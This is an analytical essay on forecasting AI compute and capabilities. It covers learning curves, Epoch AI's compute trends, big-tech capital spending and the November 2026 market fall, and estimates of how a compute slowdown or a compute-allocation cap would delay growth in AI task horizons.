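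Causation may also run from cost to production. Cheaper panels attract more buyers, which raises production, so the two would move together even if manufacturers learned nothing from experience. Lafond and colleagues stress that the causal link is not well established, although the correlation is.

*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) examines American military production in the Second World War because the needs of the battlefield, rather than price, largely determined how much factories made. Output also rose and then fell, so experience and time were less closely correlated than usual. Monthly production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling as the total built increased.

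They assembled 152 monthly series on labour productivity, unit costs for more than 500 products and indices of contract prices. Overall, they attributed the fall in costs about equally to production experience and to a time trend independent of a product's own output, though the split varied considerably between products. They couldn't tell whether experience lowered costs through practice on the factory floor or through research that grew with production.

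The table below uses the solar estimates from Lafond, Bailey and colleagues to show how far panel prices would fall in ten years under five production paths. The middle column uses the wartime split, which may not suit solar panels.

| Yearly production over the decade | Only time matters | Half time, half experience | Only experience matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles at once, then grows as before | 70% | 74% | 77% |
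| Grows as before | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Halves at once, then grows as before | 70% | 66% | 62% |
| Stays at its starting level | 70% | 59% | 45% |
| Stops | 70% | 45% | 0% |

The bottom left figure shows that nobody should take Moore's law too literally, because it has prices falling by 70% even if factories make no panels. The upper rows show that even if experience is all that matters, a subsidy that doubles output for a decade lowers the final price by only about 23%, because it adds one more doubling. Stopping the growth of production has a much larger effect. If AI chips behave similarly, a policy that held their output flat would slow the fall in prices considerably, while a one-off increase in factory capacity would do less to speed it up.

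This calculation also assumes we know whose production to count. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of the electrolysers that make hydrogen, shows that defensible models of learning can give very different cost projections from the same learning rate, partly because they differ on how much experience passes between regions and between versions of a technology. This affects predictions about export controls on AI chips. If manufacturers worldwide learn from one another, dividing the market might barely change the global cost trend, but if they learn mostly from their own output, each side could progress more slowly.

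*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) presents a model in which the level of effort put into a field has little influence on its rate of progress. The model represents invention as the recombination of existing ideas and attributes differences in the rate of improvement at least partly to technical structure, such as how strongly a design's components affect one another. If this is right, subsidies and restrictions would have less influence on progress. But the model is simple, and the wartime evidence counts against it, since production experience accounted for about half of the fall in costs.

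### Structural breaks

Forecasts from Moore's law or Wright's law assume that the measured relationship will last. But the energy records contain some structural breaks, which are lasting changes in the rate of a trend. For example, the cost of building coal-fired power stations fell for decades and then began to rise around 1980.

Farmer and Lafond ran their hindcasts through the breaks in the data rather than modeling breaks separately, so the measured errors include those the breaks caused. They conclude that breaks are too rare and too small to make forecasting useless. This supports using wide error bars, but it doesn't help predict a particular break.

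Researchers usually identify breaks in a trend with hindsight. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (2026) used a standard statistical test to find when AI patenting trends changed. In most fields of technology, the breaks cluster around 2010 and 2011. A forecaster in 2010 who extended the earlier trend would have missed the change. Patent counts also track claimed inventions and don't show how well AI systems perform.

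Progress can be uneven even without a lasting break in the trend. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied about 1.74 million product records for electronic components. In 29 capabilities that they examined closely, 77.8% of the episodes of substantial advance lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with such an advance, the first year supplied 79.3% of the total gain on average. That share is high partly because every window starts with a jump. Still, the result suggests that two or three years of AI data could easily catch a burst and make the trend look too steep, or miss one and make it look too flat.

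M'Hamdi and Jeong also tried to predict the next advance in 204 capabilities. Their forecasts were no better when they added data on competition between manufacturers and on the range of products for sale than when they used only the history of the frontier.

Policy may itself break a technology trend. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared forecasts for six energy technologies, made from various past years, with actual costs in 2019. Forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws were more accurate than those from experts, but every method underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is structural change across the energy sector, caused by widespread policies and by social and market forces. If so, governance helped change the rate of improvement, and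 forecasters who relied on the earlier rate missed the change. They may still be missing it, since *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many projections remain too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

### What the past records leave out

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, that showed no statistically significant improvement. This makes sense for a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster in 1960 could not have known that solar panels would improve and nuclear power would not. The study's error bars therefore suit a technology that will keep improving, and they probably understate the risk that a promising one will stall.

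The original collection was also uneven, because researchers included whatever data they could find. Much of it covers chemicals and comes from a single book published in 1972. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues warn of a strong sample bias in their own version, because they took examples from published studies of experience curves. Those studies were presumably more likely to cover products that stayed in production and whose costs fell steadily.

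The range of past policies matters even more for questions about governance, because past forecast errors reflect only the subsidies, safety rules and trade restrictions that governments tried. As far as these records show, no coalition of governments ever capped the world's output of transistors or banned the most advanced memory chips. Forecasters therefore can't use these errors to estimate how a strict production quota or a worldwide limit on training runs would affect AI chip prices. If they consider such policies plausible, they have to add the effects separately, with a probability for each policy.

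The tests also concern costs, while several of the most important AI trends are quantities. Farmer and Lafond say that production seems more likely than cost to depart from a steady exponential trend, and they call for better ways to judge how reliable production forecasts are. The size of the largest training run depends on both the cost of compute and how much a company chooses to spend. Their error bars give some guidance on the cost of compute but don't help predict the company's spending.

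## Chips, prices and spending behind the growth of AI compute

The compute in a training run depends on how fast each chip is, how many chips the developer uses and how long the run lasts. Epoch AI fitted a separate exponential trend to each for frontier models released since 2018, and estimated the ranges by repeating the fit on 500 random resamples of the models. The last column below extends the central rate for ten more years, which gives impossible results in some rows.

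| | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 31× |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 190× |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 70× |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62× | 1.6 million× |

The first three rates multiply to about 3.6 a year, less than the 4.17 in the last row. Epoch AI attributes the difference to missing data. Some models have a known chip count but no known run length, for example, so each trend uses a slightly different set of models. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27-fold a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from the directly measured 4.17. Developers may also have learned to use their chips more efficiently. Among 22 models with data, the share of theoretical chip speed that a run achieved grew about 1.1-fold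 a year, but Epoch AI left this out because the sample was small.

Epoch AI's headline figure is higher still, at about fivefold growth a year, with a 90% range of four to six. It covers language models since 2020, while the breakdown covers frontier models since 2018, for which Epoch AI had earlier found growth of four to five times a year. The two ranges overlap, so the figures don't really conflict.

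Growing 5 times a year rather than 4.17 makes a sixfold difference after ten years. Growth of 1.4 times a year, roughly the rate for chip speed, produces a 29-fold increase in a decade. Fivefold annual growth produces a nearly ten-million-fold increase, and the range of four to six times a year gives increases of 1 million to 60 million times. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. After ten years of fivefold annual growth from there, a training run would take about 5 × 10^33 FLOP.

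### Training runs are near their longest useful length

If the length of training runs kept growing by a factor of 1.53 a year, it would go from three months to more than 17 years in a decade. Developers would stop lengthening runs long before that, because a run that starts later can use better chips.

*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a critique of the theory behind this limit, sets out its simplest form. A developer has a fixed deadline D and chooses a starting date s. Hardware improves at a rate g, and the developer keeps the chips it starts with. The compute it can use by the deadline is proportional to

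(D − s) × e^(gs)

This is largest when D − s = 1/g, so the best length for a run is 1/g years. With g at 0.281, an estimate for hardware alone, no run should last longer than 42.6 months.

Better algorithms and growing budgets give developers more reason to wait, which raises g and shortens the best length for a training run. Epoch AI puts the limit on that length at about nine months. In the simple formula, this corresponds to a g of 1.33, or a combined gain from waiting of about 3.8-fold a year. Epoch AI finds that the length of language model training runs has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and expects it to reach nine months around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029.

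If runs then stop lengthening and nothing else changes, the growth of training compute drops to 1.41 × 1.69, or about 2.4 times a year. At that rate, training compute would grow roughly 6,000-fold in ten years. This would be an unusual case of a structural break that forecasters can anticipate, and it doesn't depend on any new law.

Developers could compensate by adding chips faster. But Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* found that the computing power used for frontier training was already growing 2.4 times a year, about as fast as the world's stock of Nvidia chips (2.3 times). Training compute can grow faster than the world's total only by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so even taking all of it would give them only a one-time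 increase to between three and five times their current compute. They could also move compute from serving customers to training, but they would lose revenue.

### How much of the hardware trend is spending

By Epoch AI's measure, additional chips account for about 40% of the growth in training compute, longer runs for 33% and faster chips for 27%. Epoch AI calculates these shares by comparing the logarithms of the three growth rates, because the rates multiply.

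More chips and longer runs both cost money, which suggests that spending is behind nearly three-quarters of the trend. Faster chips usually cost more too, so performance per dollar is a better measure of what hardware progress contributes. Epoch AI estimates that it improves by 49% a year. If compute grows 4.17-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much, spending must grow 2.8-fold, which accounts for 72% of the total on a logarithmic scale. If compute instead grows fivefold, the headline figure, spending must grow about 3.4-fold and accounts for 75%. These shares are approximate because the 49% estimate comes from a short record, but most of what people call the hardware trend comes from decisions to spend more.

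Recent shipments fit this pattern. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that their combined computing power doubled. Most of that doubling came from the larger number of chips, though one quarter at one supplier is a small sample.

Spending can't keep growing at such rates for ten years. Suppose a frontier training run costs $500 million today. With fivefold annual growth in compute and the same gains in performance per dollar, the largest run would cost over $2 trillion within seven years and about $90 trillion after ten, which is most of what the world economy now produces in a year. The fivefold rate must therefore fall during the decade, whatever governments do, though it is uncertain when it will fall and how far.

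### Chip design, electricity and algorithms

The growth rate of chip speed depends somewhat on the period measured. Epoch AI's figure is 1.6 times a year when its series starts in 2017, compared with 1.4 times a year when it starts in 2018.

Designers have made chips faster partly by storing numbers in fewer bits. Each halving, from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, has roughly doubled the number of operations per second. No format can use less than one bit, so at most two halvings remain, and numbers stored in one or two bits may not be accurate enough for training. Later gains will have to come from other improvements, such as smaller transistors, larger chips and faster connections to memory.

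Raw speed is also an incomplete measure of what customers get. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for agentic inference, which means running AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools, grew 4.6-fold between 2025 and 2026. Raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the same period, so each unit of raw compute could do about 1.8 times as much of this work as before.

Electricity limits how large a single site can grow. According to Epoch AI, the Anthropic–Amazon data centre at New Carlisle has computing power equal to about 700,000 H100 chips, a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts and capital costs of $35 billion. Epoch AI also estimates that the performance of leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019. The record for a single data centre has risen even faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024. At 2.5-fold a year, performance would grow about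 9,500-fold in ten years. Even if energy efficiency improved 1.41-fold a year, as fast as chip speed, a site with 9,500 times New Carlisle's computing power would need about 340 gigawatts, more than half of average US electricity demand. Long before then, developers would have to spread training across many sites or accept slower growth.

Algorithmic efficiency has no comparable known limit, and its rate of improvement is much less certain. The estimates Barnett collected range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Even at the lowest rate, the compute needed to match a given model would fall by a factor of 59,000 in ten years. Training a model like DeepSeek-R1 would then take about 7 × 10^19 FLOP, or a few days on a single H100. No rate in this range is likely to last that long, but a forecast based only on chips and spending will miss much of the change in what a small developer can build.

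### Why prices fall while bills rise

Some measures of AI prices have fallen sharply, while many companies are paying more than before. Both can be correct because they measure different things.

Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance, whichever model provides it, has fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Cheaper chips account for little of this. On a logarithmic scale, a 49% yearly gain in chip performance per dollar accounts for 18% of a 9-fold fall and 6% of a 900-fold one. Smaller models that match older, larger ones probably account for much of the rest, along with better software and price competition.

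Such measures usually track the price per token, a token being a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. What a customer pays for a finished task is

cost per task = price per token × tokens per task

The number of tokens used per task can rise faster than the price per token falls. A model might use 1,000 tokens to answer a programming question directly, while an agent that plans, writes code, tests it and tries again might use 100,000. If the price per token fell tenfold, the task would still cost ten times as much. The agent may well do a better job, but the fixed-capability measure excludes that change because it compares only equivalent tasks. Customers also tend to move to newer, more expensive models instead of buying last year's performance at a lower price.

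Some companies are now switching to open-weight models, or sending each task to the cheapest adequate model, because their token bills have run out of control (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026, *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*). If this spreads, the cost per task may start to fall, as the price per token already has.

The price of a fixed capability will almost certainly keep falling, but its recent rate of decline is a poor guide to prices in 2036. A 9-fold fall every year until then would make today's performance about 3.5 billion times cheaper, and chip and electricity costs would stop the decline well before that point.

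### Capital expenditure from 2025 to 2027

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $496.7 billion on property and equipment in the first nine months of 2026, up 93% from $257.4 billion a year earlier, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). The total includes buildings and electrical equipment as well as chips, and some of it is unrelated to AI. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives a slightly higher total of over $515 billion and puts the companies' full-year guidance at $720–740 billion, up from a little over $640 billion in January.

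Bank of America estimates that the largest cloud companies could spend up to $1.163 trillion in 2027, as LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports. SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centres, plans to raise its investment from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

The companies can no longer fund such growth from current income. The four largest took in $144.3 billion more from their operations than they invested in the first nine months of 2025, but only $1.3 billion more in the same months of 2026. They have cash reserves, but LaC News24 reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle also issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds over the same period in 2026. Bank of America's upper estimate for 2027 would leave the cloud companies about $163 billion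 short. The growth of compute therefore depends increasingly on how much lenders and shareholders will finance.

Forecasts for 2030 suggest that spending will grow more slowly. Gartner, a research firm, expects AI providers to spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030 (IT-Online, *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment*, 2026). The yearly figure could approach $2 trillion by 2030 (UA.News, *Gartner forecasts $4.9 trillion AI investment gap by 2030*, 2026). Citi forecasts $3.8 trillion of AI-related capital expenditure for 2030, but such forecasts differ in what they count, according to Software Strategies Blog.

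The table combines these spending paths with a 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar. The middle column for Citi starts from Gartner's 2026 figure, so it is only a rough comparison.

| Spending path | Growth in spending per year | Growth in new compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| Four largest companies, 2025 to 2026 | 1.9× | 2.9× |
| Bank of America's upper estimate for 2027 | 1.6× | 2.4× |
| Citi, 2026 to 2030 | 1.4× | 2.1× |
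| Gartner, 2026 to 2030 | 1.2× | 1.8× |
| No growth | 1.0× | 1.5× |

Epoch AI has directly measured the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter and found that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a rate between those in the first two rows. On Gartner's path, growth would slow to 1.8-fold a year even without a crash or a new law. Ten years at that rate would give about 300-fold growth. If spending stopped growing, better chips would still give 54-fold growth over the decade. That figure would be lower if falling costs depend on growing production, as the wartime evidence suggests they partly do.

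### Whether revenue can pay for it

Gartner published its spending forecast in October 2026 as part of a warning that owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to cover their announced spending, financing costs and a 12% return, but that it expected them to receive at most $3.6 trillion. It estimates that more than $3.5 trillion of the investment could face write-downs by then.

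Part of the $4.9 trillion gap comes from Gartner's decisions to stop counting at 2030 and to assume a 12% return. A data centre that opens in 2029 will earn most of its revenue after 2030, but its construction cost falls inside the period. Even if investors wanted no return, $3.6 trillion would cover only about half of the roughly $7 trillion that Gartner expects providers to spend from 2026 to 2030. Gartner doesn't expect the 12% return before the end of 2032, so its forecast allows for late profits as well as for failure.

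Gartner's forecast could easily be too low, since AI revenue has grown quickly. Anthropic's revenue rose 140% in the second quarter of 2026 and 45% in the third, to $16.8 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Gartner Warns $3.5 Trillion AI Investments In Jeopardy*. Although growth slowed sharply, 45% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or about 60% of its revenue.

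Sources also disagree about whether the world has too little AI compute or too much. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said in July that demand exceeded supply across the industry (CFO Dive, 2026). Epoch AI found in May that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than capacity. But Gartner's chief forecaster, John Lovelock, told CNBC in October that "we have more compute capacity than we have demand", and that companies were giving much of it away in free services. The use of free services doesn't show how much customers would pay, so Lovelock's point weakens the evidence from token counts, but it doesn't explain why Google Cloud's revenue grew by 82% in a year. Most likely, the large cloud companies are short of capacity while some smaller providers struggle to earn enough from theirs.

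Some shortages are physical. Intel gave a weak forecast in late October because of a shortage of memory chips, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Tumbles Alongside Qualcomm, Pushing Nasdaq to Its Worst Session* (2026). Microsoft cut $5 billion from its 2026 spending plan because outside suppliers were late delivering data-centre capacity, Fitzgerald reports. Spending cuts made for such reasons don't show that companies want less compute.

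### The market fall of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, two days after the US midterm elections, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% and S&P 500 companies lost about $2.9 trillion in market value, according to Financial Express' *Trump blames Democrats for Wall Street's massive sell-off*. Prices partly recovered, then fell again. On 25 November the Nasdaq-100 was briefly 20% below its October record, and it ended the month about 17% below it, according to The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026).

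President Trump attributed the fall on 5 November to the Democrats' victory. The Wall Street Journal also linked it to fears that the new Congress would scrutinise AI companies more closely, and other reports mentioned possible limits on data-centre construction. If these explanations are right, investors already think AI spending depends on governance.

MacCarthy and Klaus reject that account. They argue that investors had realised that AI revenue wouldn't match the investment, and note that AI shares began to fall before the vote. Share prices support them on the timing. Nvidia's shares lost 16.3% between 6 October and 4 November, while the S&P 500 lost 1.6%, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Stock Plunges Nearly 8% in Steepest Drop Since April 2025* (2026). Shares in neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out AI computing power, dropped in the week of Gartner's warning. But investors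 trade on expectations, so if they expected a Democratic victory, some of October's decline could also have been political.

The timing of the November fall doesn't quite fit the election either. Markets rose on 4 November, when the main results were known, and fell a day later. According to a Financial Times analysis summarised in Asharq Al-Awsat's *من نشوة الذكاء الاصطناعي إلى ذعر الأسواق... ماذا حدث في «وول ستريت»؟* (2026), the election triggered the sell-off, but worries about the financing of AI had been building for weeks. Hedge funds that had borrowed to buy shares then had to sell as prices fell, which deepened the losses.

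This combined account fits the evidence best, and it allows for later events in which politics was probably not the main cause. US inflation reached 3.8% and the government announced new tariffs, both of which made higher interest rates more likely. The yield on bonds of CoreWeave, a large neocloud, rose to almost 18%, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). On 4 December the Nasdaq Composite fell another 2.4% after a report that OpenAI was behind its own revenue targets, according to RTTNews' *Renewed AI Concerns Contribute To Significant Weakness On Wall Street* (2026). AI spending therefore looks sensitive to policy, but at least as sensitive to interest rates and sales.

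### How many years of supply are already settled

A fall in share prices doesn't cancel orders. According to IBTimes Australia, no Nvidia customer had cancelled one as of 5 November. The companies issued their guidance for 2026 just before the crash, when they had already spent most of the year's money.

Cloud companies also have a large backlog of payments that customers have promised for future services. According to Software Strategies Blog, Citi put the combined backlog at about $1.7 trillion in mid-2026, up 151% in a year, and Oracle alone reported $664 billion. These commitments give the companies a reason to keep building, but AI developers that miss their sales targets may try to renegotiate.

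On this evidence, existing commitments determine the worldwide supply of compute for about two years. Most of the compute that arrives in 2027 will come from chips already on order and sites under construction, so a policy or a credit shortage could delay some of it but would be unlikely to stop most of it. For 2028, companies have chosen many of the sites but may not have secured all the money, power and permits. Very little is settled from 2029 onwards. The location of new capacity is settled less far ahead than the total, because a company can still move a project that has no permit.

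Chips already in use will keep working for some years, but their share of all computing power sold shrinks quickly when sales grow fast. When sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year, each year's sales make up about 60% of everything sold so far. If that growth continues, chips sold before 2027 will provide only about 16% of the total computing power sold by the end of 2028. If growth stops, the old chips will matter much longer, so a policy that restricted new supply would make existing stocks more important.

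### RAND's ranking of forecasting signals

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) rate the robustness of the signals that people use to forecast advanced AI. They give their highest rating to compute trends, capital investment and the general shift of expert forecasts towards earlier dates. The continuation of scaling laws, the regular relationships between compute, data and model performance, gets a medium rating. Specific timeline predictions and forecasts of economic impact rank lowest.

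The ratings measure how consistent and independent each signal is. Sarma and colleagues state that the ratings don't measure how accurately a signal predicts a specific timeline, so a high rating for compute trends doesn't mean that fivefold growth will last until 2036. Language models wrote most of the report's first draft under the direction of human researchers, who fact-checked and revised it. That doesn't make the ratings wrong, but they are judgements worth checking against data.

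Epoch AI's breakdown supports the high rating for compute as a record of past growth. The growth rate barely differed between samples of the top 5, 10 and 15 models, and a separate calculation from the rate's components gave nearly the same figure.

The claim of independence is weaker. Sarma and colleagues say that compute trends "follow from hardware economics" and treat capital investment as a separate signal. But about three-quarters of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending, so both signals mostly reflect the same decisions by the same few companies. If investors lost confidence, both would weaken. A forecaster who treats them as independent reasons to expect rapid progress counts much of the evidence twice.

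Performance per dollar would be a better candidate for a signal independent of investment, at least over a few years. It rose through several shifts in investor sentiment and would probably keep rising if AI spending stalled. But it is a much weaker reason to expect rapid growth, because it supports a forecast of about 54-fold over ten years rather than ten-million-fold.

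## How far slower compute growth would delay AI capabilities

If compute grows more slowly, AI capabilities will probably improve more slowly too, but how much more slowly is disputed. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) proposes that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of capabilities. It measures capabilities by the *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, found that the horizon for software tasks at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

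People have predicted a slowdown in compute growth too early before. In the early 2020s CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued that compute growth couldn't last much longer and that a slowdown "may have already begun", but training compute has since kept growing about fourfold a year. A newer argument for a slowdown is that larger investments take longer to complete. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a developer that spends up to $1 billion on chips waits about half a year for them, but a very large data centre costing $10–30 billion takes two to three years. At around $300 billion the developer would need a new chip factory, which takes four to five years. Each further increase therefore requires someone to commit more money further ahead.

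### From compute to time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues start by assuming that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used for training, and A is algorithmic efficiency. Doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. The function F is not specified at this stage.

Efficiency improves because researchers run experiments, which also take compute. With E for experimental compute, the rate of improvement is

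dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

λ measures how much extra experimental compute helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Economists use the same equation for research in general. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E stopped growing, efficiency would still improve, but ever more slowly as A rose. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that the growth rate of A gets most of the way to this value within months, because compute is growing so fast.

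They then assume that developers keep training and experimental compute in a fixed proportion, which gives their main equation:

growth rate of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of (E + C)

The term ε is the percentage by which the horizon grows when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. The horizon's growth rate equals the growth rate of all research compute times a multiplier. The 1 in the brackets represents the direct effect of compute through larger training runs, and λ/β represents its indirect effect through better algorithms.

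The horizon and compute both grew at roughly steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so within this model ε must have been constant. If ε stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. These rates are logarithmic, so halving fourfold annual growth gives twofold annual growth.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.454 and take λ/β to be about 0.95, based on other work. These values give a multiplier of 0.89, so the horizon should grow almost as fast as compute. This fits OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025 well, since the horizon and compute grew at nearly the same rate.

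### The check on Llama and Qwen models

The rule works only if ε is constant. Whitfill and colleagues tested whether it is on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size and training compute but share nearly the same algorithms. If ε were constant, each family's models would fall on a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

They had 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. With a separate baseline for each combination of model and benchmark, a single slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation.

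The line levelled off somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the larger models with less data per parameter. When Whitfill and colleagues replaced actual compute with the compute a well-balanced training run would have needed for the same result, the R² rose to 0.949.

They don't regard this as decisive, because it covers only two model families and still shows some levelling off. A curve that allows for diminishing returns fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. In their main forecast, a compute slowdown delays AI that can do one-week tasks by two years, but with diminishing returns the delay is seven years. So if returns do diminish, the rule understates the effect of a slowdown.

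### Four years' delay, or seven

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep rising at its 2018–2025 rate, and that growth after 2030 would continue at the 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows.

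With the slowdown, models complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The delay is longer at 80% because models reach that level later, so more of the progress toward it happens during the slowdown. For the same reason, a slowdown delays long tasks more than short ones.

Both inputs have since changed. METR now uses a larger set of tasks, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of just over four months for the horizon at 80% reliability. OpenAI's spending path is less certain after the market fall of November 2026 and the company's reported revenue shortfall. The 2029 and 2033 dates are therefore outdated, though the rule may still be useful.

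Suppose the best model now has a horizon of 16 hours. A horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours, is then 3.4 doublings away. The table assumes that the horizon doubles every four months when compute grows at its recent rate. The table's compute growth rates come from worldwide chip sales and spending forecasts, which are only a rough guide to a leading developer's research compute.

| Growth of compute per year | Doubling time of the horizon | From 16 to 167 hours |
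|---|---|---|
| 2.5×, the recent rate | 4 months | 14 months |
| 1.8×, Gartner's spending forecast | 6.2 months | 21 months |
| 1.6×, half the recent rate | 8 months | 27 months |
| 1.5×, better chips but no growth in spending | 9.2 months | 31 months |

Halving the growth rate of compute would delay AI that can complete one-month tasks by a little over a year. But if a model could complete 16-hour tasks in 2026 and the four-month doubling time held, its successors would complete one-month tasks (167 working hours) in 2027 or early 2028. OpenAI's projected slowdown was due to begin at roughly that time, so it would hardly affect this milestone.

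The rule is better suited to estimating delays to the next few milestones, because the calculation can't be extended over the whole decade. Thirty doublings from 16 hours would give a horizon of more than eight million working years, which has no practical meaning.

### Whether AI can speed up its own research without more compute

Whitfill and colleagues state that their model rules out a *software intelligence explosion*. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes this as a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without needing more hardware. If this happened, slower compute growth might delay AI capabilities very little.

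The case for a software intelligence explosion starts with the claim, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, that soon after AI can fully automate AI research, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates a roughly 60% chance that such an explosion would compress at least three years of progress into one year or less, and a roughly 20% chance that it would compress at least ten. These estimates depend heavily on the assumed values of three parameters.

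The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that researchers need compute to test their ideas. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting for results. Forethought considers this the best objection, but expects compute to become a serious obstacle only in the late stages. That view is more convincing if better researchers can learn more from each experiment, and less so if the important discoveries appear only in large, expensive training runs.

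Whitfill and colleagues considered adding human labour to their model. If labour counts for about two-thirds of the research input and OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But AI could make the effective workforce grow much faster. If it grew tenfold a year while compute grew fourfold, and the other values stayed the same, halving the growth of compute would slow the horizon's growth by only about 28%. That figure is probably too low, because automated researchers also run on compute.

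The strongest recent evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development comes from METR's 2026 report on Anthropic. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR found that AI progress at Anthropic accelerated in late 2025 and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. This is hard to reconcile with the view that capabilities grow in strict proportion to compute. However, METR relied on unpublished data and Anthropic's internal measure of capability, so outsiders can't easily check the result.

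Dwarkesh Patel, an interviewer who covers AI, argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI systems went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving what he describes as a Millennium Prize problem. He thinks AI can find many results in both fields through persistence and great skill. The comparison is imperfect because a mathematician can check a proof with few resources, while an AI researcher may need thousands of chips to test an idea.

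Noahpinion summarises the technologist Ramez Naam's argument that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short parts of the research process. Naam also thinks diminishing returns mean further progress will require exponentially more compute and money, and in September 2026 he saw no sign that progress was accelerating. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that it has accelerated, but they find that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

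Naam's claim about the pace looks doubtful. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. But it attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new training method can temporarily raise the pace without a feedback loop, so the acceleration doesn't settle the argument.

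The METR report still persuaded many people to expect advanced AI sooner. *Quickly, There’s No Time*, a November 2026 essay, argues that this shift is welcome but that some people have shifted their expectations too far, and that the companies' own statements should have prompted much of the shift months earlier.

AI probably helps speed up research now. It is much less clear whether it could do so without more compute, because developers' compute was growing quickly throughout the period METR studied. The proportional rule is therefore least reliable for a policy that freezes the supply of chips but lets companies automate their research.

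### Capping the share of compute that goes to research

A government could also limit how companies use their chips without restricting the supply. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) proposes capping the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research, which includes training new models, running experiments, generating data and using AI internally for any of these. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

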